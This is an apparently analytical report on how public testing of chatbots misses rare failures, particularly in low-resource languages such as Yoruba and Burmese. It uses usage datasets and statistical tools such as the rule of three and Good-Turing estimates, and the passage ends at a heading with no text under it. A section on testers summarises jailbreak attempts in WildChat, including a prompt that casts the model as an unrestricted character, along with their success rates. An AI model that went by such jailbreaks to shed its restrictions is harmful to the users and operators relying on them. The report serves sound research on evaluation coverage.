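# Long-tail inputs to public chatbots: what users seldom try and what goes wrong there

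## How the public tests a chatbot, and what the long tail is

A public chatbot is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers whatever its users type. Companies test these programs before release, and users keep testing them afterwards, mostly unpaid and in public. They try odd requests, catch mistakes and post screenshots on sites such as Reddit.

Some questions rarely come up in this kind of testing. A student in Nigeria might ask, in Yoruba, what the country's total fertility rate was in 2023. The question is harmless and dull, and an official survey has the answer. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) put 100 such questions, written by native speakers and statistics experts, to eight language models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 answered 22 correctly in Yoruba and 28 in English, so it mostly failed because it lacked the figures in any language, and asking in Yoruba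 made the results somewhat worse. People who post chatbot failures online are unlikely to have tried such a question, and a wrong answer would make a poor screenshot because readers couldn't spot the error without looking up the figure.

### Who tests, and why

Public probing is the informal testing of a released chatbot by its users, who post what they find. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 people who did this in the first weeks after ChatGPT appeared. The researchers sought out the most active people in the online discussion and asked each for further names, so the interviews show what motivates the keenest testers but can't be used to estimate how many testers there are. The group included professors, software engineers, an artist and someone who kept the inventory at a weed farm. Most tested on their own time, out of curiosity or for fun.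 Many also worried about the harm these systems might do, and some wanted a job or an audience. One had asked ChatGPT to rewrite a rap song in the style of the *Canterbury Tales* and estimated that 100,000 people saw the result. Others treated testing as a sport with a fixed goal, such as getting the model to explain how to raise the dead.

The other large motive is complaint. Someone using the chatbot for work or company runs into a problem and posts about it. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used a language model to sift 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, keeping 575,000 as being about harms from AI. That count is generous, since about three in ten of the kept posts that the researchers checked by hand did not belong. Plain frustration appeared in 45% of the kept posts and false or inaccurate output in 16%. Li, Ma and colleagues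 (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, studied Reddit discussions of seven chatbots and also found that people complained most often about answers they could not rely on.

### Three steps before anyone hears of a failure

A chatbot's failure becomes publicly known only if someone tries the input, notices that the answer is faulty, and posts it.

For the fertility question to be tried, a person who writes Yoruba has to think of asking it. Noticing a bad answer can be hard too. Anyone can see that a chatbot should not teach necromancy, but spotting a wrong statistic takes a second source. An answer can also be poor without being wrong. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked a model adapted to African languages whether a business could sue a competitor who was defaming it online. In English, the model began by defining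 defamation and explaining that the statement must reach a third party. In Hausa, another major Nigerian language, it began by saying that expert advisers can help protect a business. A Hausa speaker who sees only the Hausa reply cannot know that the English reply gave more legal information.

Only some of the remaining cases are posted online. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of 163,487 posts from eight Reddit forums, notes that people tend to report what is unusual, frustrating or costly, so routine and subtle failures may never appear. The study also excluded every post that was not in English, so it would have missed a complaint written in Yoruba. Some users also have good reason not to post. *Trust, Safety, and Accuracy* (2026) describes women in India who ask chatbots everyday pregnancy questions because stigma or privacy concerns make them hesitate to ask a doctor. They are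 unlikely to share those conversations on Reddit.

### What people need, what they ask and what they try as a test

We can sort the messages that people send to a chatbot into kinds, which can be as broad as a language or as narrow as a question in Yoruba about fasting while pregnant. Let the real-use distribution, *p*(*x*), give the share of all messages that belongs to kind *x*. Let the probing distribution, *q*(*x*), give the share of kind *x* among only the messages people send to test the chatbot.

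The long tail consists of the many kinds of message that are each rare in *p* but together make up a sizeable part of use. If 1,000 kinds each account for one message in 10,000, together they make up a tenth of all messages. Kinds also multiply quickly. For example, the same question typed with and without accent marks gives a language model two different inputs. The marks can change the meaning, too. O'Brien and Asadu (2021) reported for the Associated Press that the Yoruba letters *ogun* can mean war, twenty or the god of iron, depending on the accent marks.

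An input can be rare in tests (*q*) but common in real use (*p*). People often ask a chatbot to make an email more polite, but few testers would send that request to try to make it fail. Requests to raise the dead, by contrast, are common in tests and rare in real use. The difference also matters in the long tail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that health questions in Yoruba make up one in 1,000 real messages and one in a million test messages. Ten million real messages would then contain 10,000 such questions, while ten million test messages would contain ten.

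Neither distribution measures what people need. A person who gets two bad answers in Yoruba may switch to English or give up. The Yoruba questions then disappear from *p*, though the person still needs the answers. The World Bank blog post *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026) argues that models often lack the accuracy to be useful in the places where information is hardest to get. If so, a small share of use can reflect poor service rather than a lack of demand.

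When someone complains about a fault, the message that went wrong was ordinary use, so it belongs to *p*. Any messages they then send to see whether the fault happens again belong to *q*.

### Safety training, refusals and the tools around them

A language model first learns from a very large body of text. Safety training then teaches it to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual methods: further training on examples of safe answers, learning from people's judgements of the model's replies, and red teaming, organised attempts to make the model fail so that its developers can fix the problems. Inie and colleagues also use "red teaming" for what hobbyists do, but keeping the term for organised work is clearer.

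A model can err by answering a request it should refuse or by refusing one it should answer. It can also give a reply that neither helps nor refuses. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested models in ten African languages and found that harmful requests often failed because the replies were too garbled to help anyone. A crude count would make these failures look like safety, but a model that can't follow a harmful question in Yoruba will probably also struggle with a harmless one.

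Many products add a guardrail classifier, a separate model that labels a message or reply as safe or unsafe, sometimes with the type of harm, so that the product can block unsafe text. Users may be unable to tell whether the chatbot refused or the classifier triggered a block.

Researchers can't read tens of thousands of replies in two dozen languages, so they use an automatic judge, a model that decides whether a reply was a refusal, harmful or correct. Afolabi and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to mark the replies to their Nigerian questions and left a check by human markers for later. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, used GPT-4o-mini and had people check 600 examples. They agreed with the judge 92.5% of the time, and it wrongly marked replies as refusals more often than it missed real ones. Such errors affect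 any percentage based on a judge's marks. Anyanwu and colleagues warn that they are worst in languages the judge reads badly, which are also the languages where a reliable count would be most useful.

Red teaming began as a military exercise in which one side plays the enemy. An early and large effort on language models, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) from the AI company Anthropic, produced a public set of 38,961 attacks. People do this work for different reasons. Among those interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), one wanted to check models against the European Union's AI Act and others had come to it through competitions. They all aim to draw out bad behaviour, and almost all such testing has been in English, according to Anyanwu and colleagues. Developers do test models in other languages for other purposes. Anthropic's *Multilingual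 support* page gives its current models' scores in a range of languages as a percentage of their English scores, but these come from a translated exam of knowledge and reasoning, which does not show what the models will refuse.

### High-, mid- and low-resource languages

A low-resource language is one with little digital text for training a model, even if many people speak it. Developers seldom publish what a model was trained on, so researchers have to estimate how much of each language it saw. Aziz and colleagues base their estimate on each language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and sort their 23 languages as follows.

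| Tier | Share of Common Crawl | Languages tested |
|---|---|---|
| High-resource | above 1% | English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Russian, Chinese, Japanese |
| Mid-resource | 0.1% to 1% | Arabic, Korean, Thai, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi, Persian |
| Low-resource | below 0.1% | Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Yoruba |

The tiers follow a language's presence on the web rather than its number of speakers. Dutch is in a higher tier than Hindi, and the bottom tier includes Swahili, the most widely spoken native African language, and Yoruba, which has some 42 million speakers. By the World Bank's figures, English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses. Languages within the bottom tier also differ widely in how much digital text they have. As *IrokoBench* (2024) points out, Africa has more than 2,000 languages, and many of them have far less than Swahili,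 so results for Swahili are weak evidence about the rest.

The amount of text available in a language only roughly predicts how well a model will perform in it. Nigerian Pidgin has about 1,600 Wikipedia articles, the fewest of the four Nigerian languages that Afolabi and colleagues tested, yet the models did nearly as well in it as in English. Pidgin grew out of English, so a model that works well in English can process much of it.

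### The case for the crowd

This section examines the claim that millions of users, each trying whatever they like, test a chatbot thoroughly. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it described the release as a step in "iterative deployment", admitted that the model would sometimes respond to harmful instructions, and said it was eager for users' feedback. That plan relies on a weaker version of the claim, that the public will find a good part of what the company missed.

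Public testing has several advantages, beginning with the number of people who take part. Within a few days, more than a million people had run experiments of every kind on ChatGPT, according to an essay in Communications of the ACM. If one in twenty had sent a single trick question, there would have been 50,000 attempts, more than Anthropic's whole published set.

Users also bring experiences that a test team lacks, and they can find faults without knowing how the software works. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021), in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, describe how Twitter users found that the site's picture-cropping software favoured white faces over Black ones, although the company had already tested it for bias. They also describe a team that spent months removing racial and gender bias from an image-captioning program and learned only after release that it was labelling mosques and synagogues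 as churches. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) cites similar problems that users found in search engines, review sites and machine translation after expert auditors had missed them.

Testers are also persistent. Inie and colleagues report that failures surfaced within hours of each big company's release of a new model, and that testers freely borrowed and varied one another's tricks. One interviewee described spending an hour or two on a question he had not really meant to ask. Complaints strengthen the case because they come from ordinary use, so they show what people have actually asked, which a hired tester has to guess.

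Much of this effort may go to kinds of input that have already been tested. Borrowing a good trick adds attempts but no new kinds of input, and one interviewee estimated that perhaps a dozen people were actively trading ideas on Twitter. If *q*(*x*) is zero, running a thousand times as many tests still won't test *x*. Complaints cover more of *p*, but they have to get past the other two steps. Anyone could see the Twitter fault in the picture, whatever language they spoke, whereas the student given the wrong fertility rate doesn't know it is wrong and so has no reason to complain.

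## What people ask compared with what testers try

OpenAI can count the messages people send to ChatGPT, and it has published some of the results since 2025. Test messages are much harder to count because a log records what someone typed but not why. Any comparison of real use (*p*) with probing (*q*) therefore relies on fairly good measurements of *p* and rough proxies for *q*.

### What people ask ChatGPT

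*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest account of real use. OpenAI's economists wrote it with David Deming of Harvard, and the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organisation, released it as a working paper in September 2025. It covers ChatGPT's use from its launch to July 2025, by which time about a tenth of the world's adults had adopted it. OpenAI's summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*, gives 700 million weekly users and a sample of 1.5 million conversations. Those users sent 18 billion messages a week, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), or about 26 each.

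OpenAI's model GPT-5 sorted the sampled messages, and no researcher read them. Deming explained the method in a newsletter, Forklightning. The model assigned each message to one of 24 topics, using up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation as context, and the researchers then combined the topics into a few broad groups. To check the model's labels, they compared them with people's judgements on a set of public conversations. Deming still calls the sorting more art than science, because it is often hard to tell much from a single message.

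Most of what people ask is ordinary. Practical guidance, which includes tutoring, how-to advice and health tips, made up 28.3% of messages, writing 28.1% and looking for information 21.3%. More than half of the writing requests asked ChatGPT to edit, criticise or translate text the user already had. Programming made up 4.2%, less than Deming had expected.

Newer figures are broadly similar. In OpenAI's October 2026 data, practical advice was the largest category at 28.1%, and coding help made up 4.6% (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). About one message in five is now a request for information (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Data*). Personal use has grown relative to work, whose share fell from 51.6% to 32.2% (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*). The fastest-growing use in the summer of 2026 was making and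 analysing images and other media, at 7.8% of messages (OpenAI, 2026, *From asking to doing*).

All these numbers describe one company's individual accounts. OpenAI's page of current figures, *Signals individual data* (2026), warns that they exclude business accounts and the coding tool Codex, and so probably understate technical and business use.

They also reveal little about the long tail. With only 24 topics, a question about Nigeria's fertility rate falls into the same group as a question about a pop star. The work data are more detailed. Chatterji and colleagues matched messages to a US government list of 332 job activities, which are grouped into 41 broader ones. Five of the 41 accounted for nearly half of all work messages, while none of the 31 outside the top ten accounted for more than 1% of messages. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) announced figures for 165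 activities in nearly 100 countries, which is the most detailed public view of work use so far. But when the researchers broke work use down by occupation, they protected users' privacy by leaving a cell blank if too few people fell into it, which also removed the rarest uses from the published record.

### Who the users are and what they speak

More than half of ChatGPT's active users now write mainly in a language other than English, most commonly Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Since July 2023, the number of weekly users has grown fastest, in relative terms, in Africa and Asia. That growth may have started from a very small base, so it doesn't show that either continent now sends most of the messages.

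Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had the largest percentage gains among languages with at least a million active users. Burmese, at least, is a low-resource language. ChatGPT had more than a billion users by August 2026, so a language with a million users accounts for about one user in a thousand, which is a small share of *p* but as many people as live in a large city.

A million users was also the cut-off for that ranking, so it can't show whether Yoruba or Khmer, for example, is growing even faster. OpenAI assigns each person only the language they use in the most messages, so someone who writes five messages in English, four in Yoruba and one in Pidgin counts as an English user. The count of people may therefore understate how much people use smaller languages, especially where they switch between several.

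The mix of ChatGPT users has also changed by sex and age. According to Entrepreneur's *Here’s How People Are Actually Using ChatGPT, According to OpenAI*, 80% of users were male in the chatbot's first months. OpenAI does not ask for a user's sex, so it goes by first names. Among users whose names it could classify, 37% had typically feminine names in January 2024 and 52% in July 2025. Among users who gave their age, people under 26 had sent nearly half of all messages up to mid-2025, and the share from people over 35 rose in almost every country over the following year.

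### Three public collections of conversations

Outside researchers can't search OpenAI's logs, so they have had to find other ways of gathering conversations. Each way attracts a different crowd.

For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues put two free chatbots, running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on Hugging Face, a website where programmers share models. Anyone could use them without an account after agreeing twice that the team could publish the conversation. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the researchers collected 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 internet addresses.

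English made up 53% of the messages and replies, Chinese 13% and Russian 12%. Much of that mix is due to the free access, which was especially useful in places where OpenAI did not provide ChatGPT. Three in ten users had IP addresses in three of those places: Russia, mainland China and Hong Kong. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, a classifier labelled 61.9% of the English ones as writing and creative assistance. That is about twice the share that writing has in ChatGPT itself, although the two sets of labels don't match exactly. Zhao and colleagues expected their visitors to come mostly from the IT world, yet only 6.7% of the conversations were labelled as coding. They also suspected that anonymity drew people who wanted to say things they would not say under their own account.

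WildChat has since grown to several million conversations, but the later ones need to be used with care. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes caused by automated use, in which someone sends the same template over and over to translate text or pick out names. It therefore used only conversations from before September 2024. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) counts over 2.6 million users and nearly 4.7 million conversations in the larger version, and nearly 95% of those users appear just once. The other 5%, some 130,000 users, must have produced almost half of the conversations, about 17 each. A "user" here is an internet address, so one person whose address changes counts as several users. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), which studied the stories people asked for, says that the users' age, sex and background are unknown and that heavy users are over-represented, but still considers WildChat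 probably the best public dataset.

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains one million conversations held between April and August 2023 on a website for comparing models. Visitors could talk to any of 25 models, or to two side by side, and the researchers published regular leaderboards to keep people interested. Nearly half of the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, the site's default model. The researchers grouped 100,000 English conversations by similarity into 20 clusters. Five clusters dealt with coding and software, which they describe as the majority of questions, and three dealt with unsafe topics. Some clusters held many near-copies of one template, perhaps sent by scripts.

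*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects 142,808 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity made public through shared links. The researchers found the links by searching the Internet Archive. ChatGPT accounts for 72% of the conversations. They span 95 languages, with 61.8% in English, 18.0% in Japanese and less than 3% in any other language. The users did not know that researchers would read their conversations, so they had no reason to write for an audience, but they did choose afterwards what to make public.

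These choices affect how much offensive or sexual material each collection contains. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, where people were anonymous, about 3% in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 2.9% in ShareChat. It flagged 0.16% in ShareGPT, an older collection of conversations that people published through a browser extension. These rates from the same tool differ almost fortyfold, and much of the difference must come from who took part and what they were willing to let others see.

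### What people choose to publish

ShareChat uses the same 24 topic labels as the NBER study, so the two can be compared directly to see which conversations people choose to post. Three of the broad topics compare as follows.

| Topic | Share of real ChatGPT messages | Share in ShareChat | Real share divided by published share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 28.1% | 10.6% | 2.7 |
| Seeking information | 21.3% | 34.2% | 0.6 |
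| Technical help | 5% to 12% | 12.4% (average of five chatbots) | 0.4 to 1.0 |

Writing tasks make up nearly three times as large a share of real chatbot use as of the conversations people publish. Someone who uses a chatbot to polish a cover letter has little reason to show the conversation to strangers, and some reason to keep it private. A conversation in which someone looked up a fact is easier to share, perhaps to settle an argument.

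ShareChat's ChatGPT conversations run from May 2023 to August 2025. Within that period, technical help fell from nearly 12% of real messages to 5% in a year, so its share in ShareChat may reflect the older conversations. The dates can't explain the gap in writing, because writing's share of real use was even higher earlier, at 34%. Errors in sorting messages by topic are a more serious concern. Yan and colleagues assigned topics with a much smaller model than GPT-5. Its labels matched people's on 82% of 100 English test messages, and on average it left 19% of messages under "other" or unknown. Some of the missing writing requests may be in that group, but nearly all of it would have to be writing to close the gap.

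Posts *about* chatbots can mislead further. An article in Harvard Business Review named therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI, based on discussions on forums such as Reddit and Quora. Deming notes that the nearest category in the NBER data, relationships and personal reflection, makes up 1.9% of messages. The forum ranking doesn't include shares, so any ratio would be a guess, but companionship clearly ranks far higher in online discussion than in use.

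### What testers try

Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to break its rules, are the easiest tests to recognise in a log. Many circulate on social media, and Zhao and colleagues found users pasting them word for word. The researchers counted attempts with the seven most prominent jailbreaks in WildChat, and treated an attempt as successful if either of two classifiers flagged the chatbot's reply.

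Together the seven texts appeared 9,845 times. At most 1,297 users sent them, since some people may have used more than one. The best known tells the model to play a character with no restrictions. It had the most users, 531, but worked only 16% of the time, while the other six worked between 38% and 71% of the time. Three were for sexual material, judging by their names, and these accounted for two thirds of the total.

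These figures support the suspicion that much testing repeats earlier testing. Nearly ten thousand attempts covered seven texts, and all aimed to get around the model's restrictions, so none tested whether ChatGPT can answer, for example, a tax question in Hausa.

These seven prompts also show how hard it is to separate *p* from *q*. The most frequent one asks for an explicit interactive story, and 211 users sent it 3,903 times, an average of more than 18 times each. Someone testing whether a trick works needs to try it only a few times. Most of these users presumably wanted the story, so their messages are real use even though they look like attacks. The number of WildChat messages sent purely as tests of these seven prompts could therefore be far below 9,845, though that figure leaves out other kinds of tests.

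The conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M show a similar pattern. Zheng and colleagues count a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if the moderation tool flagged any of the user's messages. By that measure, 3% of conversations with Vicuna-13B were attempts, compared with 23% of those with the larger Vicuna-33B. Vicuna-33B also produced flagged text in 95% of the conversations with an attempt, while Llama-2-13B-chat, which had safety training, did so in 6%. Perhaps users found out which model would produce such text and went back to it. If so, much of the apparent testing was again people getting content they wanted.

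Even so, the website is the best stand-in for *q* among the three collections, because many of its visitors came to see how models compare. Their interest in forbidden content was narrow: of the 54,427 conversations that the tool flagged, 62% involved sexual content and under 2% self-harm. Zheng and colleagues found that the tool misses a lot, so these proportions describe only what it catches.

Paid testing can draw on an even narrower group of people. Zheng and colleagues list, for comparison, a set of 338,704 conversations, all in one language, that Anthropic gathered from 143 people to train its models to be helpful and harmless. Each person contributed more than 2,300 conversations on average, so a few people's interests can shape a large dataset.

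Interviews help explain why people test chatbots, but they don't measure how common each motive or kind of test is. The hobbyists whom Inie and colleagues interviewed were early testers, from a time when most of ChatGPT's users were men. It is unclear whether today's hobbyists resemble them, so the evidence on *q* may be outdated. Women, older people and people in poorer countries have since become a larger share of users. If testers have changed more slowly, they now differ more from users as a whole.

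WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M did not require an account and do not record age or sex, so nobody can use them to calculate how over- or under-represented women or people over 35 are among testers.

### How large the gap is, by language

Language is the only feature for which we can calculate a ratio of real use to testing. Zhao and colleagues ran the same language detector over several collections and counted messages and replies the same way in each. The table uses WildChat as a stand-in for real use and LMSYS-Chat-1M for testing. A ratio above 1 means the language is tested less than its use would warrant.

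| Language | WildChat (for *p*) | LMSYS-Chat-1M (for *q*) | *p* divided by *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.9% | 78.0% | 0.7 |
| Chinese | 13.4% | 2.5% | 5.4 |
| Russian | 11.6% | 2.8% | 4.2 |
| French | 3.4% | 1.5% | 2.3 |
| Spanish | 2.7% | 2.4% | 1.1 |
| German | 1.3% | 1.5% | 0.8 |
| All others | 14.7% | 11.3% | 1.3 |

The figures for Chinese and Russian are probably too high, since the free chatbot was unusually attractive to people who could not get ChatGPT in their own countries. The figure for Spanish is probably too low. Spanish is ChatGPT's largest language after English, but it makes up very little of WildChat because people in Spain and Latin America could use ChatGPT itself.

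OpenAI's own figures offer a check on the total. If more than half of users mainly write in languages other than English, and they send about as many messages as English speakers, then those languages make up more than 50% of real use, compared with 22% of LMSYS-Chat-1M. That gives a ratio of at least 2.3 for all of them together, against 2.1 from the table's stand-in for real use. The check is loose because the OpenAI figure dates from 2026 and the LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations from 2023, and ChatGPT spread to many more countries in between.

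Published conversations can be even more unevenly split between languages. ShareGPT was 92% English, 0.2% Chinese and 0.00% Russian, so anyone studying it would have been very unlikely to find a fault in a Russian answer. ShareChat is more mixed, mainly because of its Japanese conversations, which suggests that countries differ in how readily people share chats as well as in how many speakers they have.

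A ratio for one low-resource language would be more useful than any of these, but the datasets can't provide a good one. Zhao and colleagues group all but the six largest languages as "other". They list a language only if it appears in more than 100 user prompts, which gives them 68 languages, but 100 prompts out of some 2.6 million could be the work of one person. The count also depends on the language-detection software. Zheng and colleagues used a different detector and found 154 languages in LMSYS-Chat-1M, where Zhao and colleagues found 65. At least a million people use ChatGPT mainly in Burmese. If testers wrote in Burmese as often as users do, about 1,000 of the website's million conversations would have been in Burmese, but the actual share hasn't been published.

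Even if a language's share of the tests matches its share of user messages, the tests may not cover the range of things its users ask for. Every test in Burmese, for example, could ask for the same joke.

### Testers use chatbots too

People who test chatbots also ask them for recipes, help with tax forms and advice about their children. They are practised at spotting errors and know where to post them, so their everyday use could make up for much of what their deliberate tests leave out.

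How much it makes up for depends on how closely their daily lives resemble other people's. Suppose a share *s* of all real messages comes from people who also test. Write *p*<sub>T</sub>(*x*) for the share of kind *x* in those people's ordinary messages, and *p*<sub>O</sub>(*x*) for its share in everyone else's. Real use is then a blend of the two:

*p*(*x*) = *s* · *p*<sub>T</sub>(*x*) + (1 − *s*) · *p*<sub>O</sub>(*x*)

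If testers ask about cooking as often as other users do, *p*<sub>T</sub> and *p*<sub>O</sub> are equal for cooking, and testers will run into the common faults in recipes without looking for them. If no tester writes in Burmese, *p*<sub>T</sub> is zero for Burmese. Every Burmese message then comes from other users, so the testers' skill at noticing faults doesn't help there.

The evidence on topics favours the objection. Deming found that people in very different occupations use ChatGPT in similar ways. Making decisions and solving problems ranked first or second among work uses in every occupation with enough data to rank the top two. According to OpenAI's June 2026 figures, people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up and have tried twice as many distinct tasks. A programmer who starts with code will probably ask about a rash or a rental contract eventually.

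Anyone who uses a chatbot every day will also get some inadequate answers in ordinary conversations. Yan and colleagues had a model judge whether chatbots fully dealt with each user request in published conversations. Claude did so for 88% of requests, ChatGPT for 83% and Perplexity for 67%. The remaining requests aren't all errors, because they include partial answers and conversations that simply stopped. The researchers checked the judging model only on English conversations.

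It is less certain whether users recognise these faults. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) examines a sample of 100,000 everyday WildChat conversations for failures, leaving out jailbreaks and explicit material. Such conversations are the right place to look for faults that users overlook. However, the sample is all in English, which excludes more than half of the WildChat transcripts.

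In daily life, the topics a person asks about vary much more than their languages, their age or the country whose laws apply to them. Translation, which makes up 4.5% of ChatGPT messages, is a partial exception because it leads people to request text in languages they never write themselves. A tester in London who can't read Burmese might ask for a letter to a landlord in that language and be unable to tell whether the result was clumsy or wrong.

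## How likely a rare failure is to be missed

If a chatbot sometimes gets one kind of question wrong, the chance that testers expose the fault depends on how many test messages they send, how many of those contain that kind of question, and how often the chatbot answers it wrong.

### The chance that every test misses

Let *q* be that kind's share of test messages and *f* the chance that the chatbot fails when someone tries it. One test message exposes the fault with probability *qf*, because the message has to be of the right kind and the answer has to go wrong. It misses with probability 1 − *qf*. If testers send *n* messages independently, so that nobody's choice depends on anyone else's, the chance that all of them miss is

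(1 − *qf*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≈ *e*<sup>−*nqf*</sup>

The product *nqf* is the average number of failures the tests produce. If *nqf* is 3, there is about a 5% chance that every test misses the failure. The chance is 37% if *nqf* is 1 and 90% if it is 0.1.

In real use, people send *N* messages, of which a share *p* are of this kind, so the expected number of failures is *Npf*. The formula for the chance of a miss includes neither *N* nor *p*, so a fault can affect many people without being any easier to find by deliberate testing.

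The formula assumes that testers recognise and post every failure they cause. If they do so for only one failure in ten, they need ten times as many tests for the same chance of posting one.

### Skew and scale

The two illustrations below assume a million test messages and a chatbot that fails one time in ten on the question at issue (*f* = 0.1). For real use, they use the 18 billion messages a week that ChatGPT's users were sending by mid-2025. The values of *p*, *q*, *n* and *f* are invented.

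| Illustration | Share of use (*p*) | Share of tests (*q*) | Average failures in tests (*nqf*) | Chance that all tests miss | Failures in use each week (*Npf*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, representative tests | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0.00005 | 180,000 |
| A, skewed tests | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.1 | 0.90 | 180,000 |
| B, representative tests | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 0.1 | 0.90 | 1,800 |

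In illustration A, a million representative tests would almost certainly find the fault. If testers try that kind of question a hundred times less often than users ask it, they will probably miss the fault, while 180,000 answers go wrong every week. They would miss it because their tests are skewed, and a million messages would be enough if they chose them differently.

In illustration B, the tests match real use perfectly but still miss the fault nine times in ten, because a million messages are too few for a question this rare. Testers would need about 30 million messages to have a 95% chance of finding the fault, or 3 billion if the question came up a hundred times less often in tests than in real use.

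Complaints from ordinary users can make up for some of this. If one in 10,000 failures led to a post, there would be 18 posts a week in illustration A and about one every five or six weeks in illustration B. For a fault that users can't recognise, such as a wrong fertility rate, the share of failures that lead to a post could be close to zero.

The value of *f* is uncertain too, because a chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so one good answer doesn't show that the next will be good. For *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent the same harmful requests to five safety-trained models thousands of times. Many requests that got a safe reply at first eventually got a harmful one. The researchers also found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the chance of a harmful reply by several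 orders of magnitude, so two people who ask for the same thing may face very different risks.

### No failures in *n* tests

Suppose testers have sent *n* messages and never seen a particular failure. If the true failure rate among test messages were *r*, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when *nr* is about 3, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So if the failure rate were above 3/*n*, the testers would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound.

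*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths in their series of keyhole operations. After 100 operations without a death, the death rate could still be 3%. The rule is a good approximation when *n* is above about 30.

If a chatbot passes a million tests without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is three per million messages. Even if the tests matched real use exactly, there could still be up to 54,000 failures in a week of 18 billion messages.

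The rule also works for subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for drug trials. But each subgroup's bound depends on the number of tests in that subgroup. If 100 of a million clean tests were in Burmese, the bound for Burmese is 3%, not three in a million. In illustration A with skewed tests, the million messages include, on average, one question of the kind that fails. One clean test gives an upper bound of 95%, so it reveals almost nothing about the failure rate.

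### Kinds that nobody has tried

The rule of three deals with failures, but a related method estimates how much of the input testers have not yet seen. I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on this kind of problem while trying to break German Enigma ciphers in the Second World War, according to *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012).

Suppose testers have sent 10,000 messages, and 800 kinds of message appear exactly once among them. The chance that the next test message will be of a new kind is called the unseen mass. Its Good–Turing estimate is 800 divided by 10,000, or 8%.

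This is because, if the 10,000 messages are shuffled, the last one is of a new kind only if its kind appears exactly once in the whole set. Each message is equally likely to come last, so the chance of this is the number of kinds seen once divided by *n*.

*Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* gives a limit on the estimate's absolute error for any mix of messages. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that the relative error shrinks reliably only under assumptions about the distribution. An estimate of 8% from a large sample is therefore fairly safe, while an estimate of one in a million could be wrong by a large factor.

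The answer also depends on how finely someone sorts the inputs. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extended the idea from kinds that never appear to all kinds that appear fewer than five times. They sorted 275 hospital admissions by the first four characters of the main diagnosis code and estimated that about 95% of cases belonged to such thinly covered kinds. The same records would look well covered if they were sorted into a handful of broad categories, and so would chatbot tests sorted only by language.

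Software engineers use the Good–Turing estimate to decide when to stop fuzzing, or feeding a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs to see what breaks. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if no error has appeared, the estimate gives an upper limit on the chance that the next input will expose one. A first error would be a new kind of result, so it can't be more likely than seeing any new kind of result.

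That limit applies to the tester's own stream of inputs. *STADS* (2018) found that an estimate from one fuzzing run carried over fairly well to other runs of similar length that used the same program, fuzzing tool and starting inputs. It also found large errors early in a run, when the tool was still changing its inputs in response to earlier results. People who test chatbots also change their inputs whenever a new trick spreads.

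Good–Turing and the rule of three therefore describe only *q*. The jailbreak attempts counted in WildChat are an extreme case because they used only seven texts. If each text appeared at least twice, the Good–Turing estimate for those attempts is zero, no matter how little of real use they cover.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea for companies deciding whether to release a model. It estimates the chance that the next message will produce a type of failure testers haven't seen before. An ordinary 95% bound assumes the company fixed the number of tests in advance. If the company instead checks after every test and stops as soon as the result looks good, it has many chances to stop on a lucky streak. The paper's method stays valid however often the company checks. It can also handle test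 tasks drawn from a different distribution than real use, provided the company knows how the two differ.

### From tests to real use

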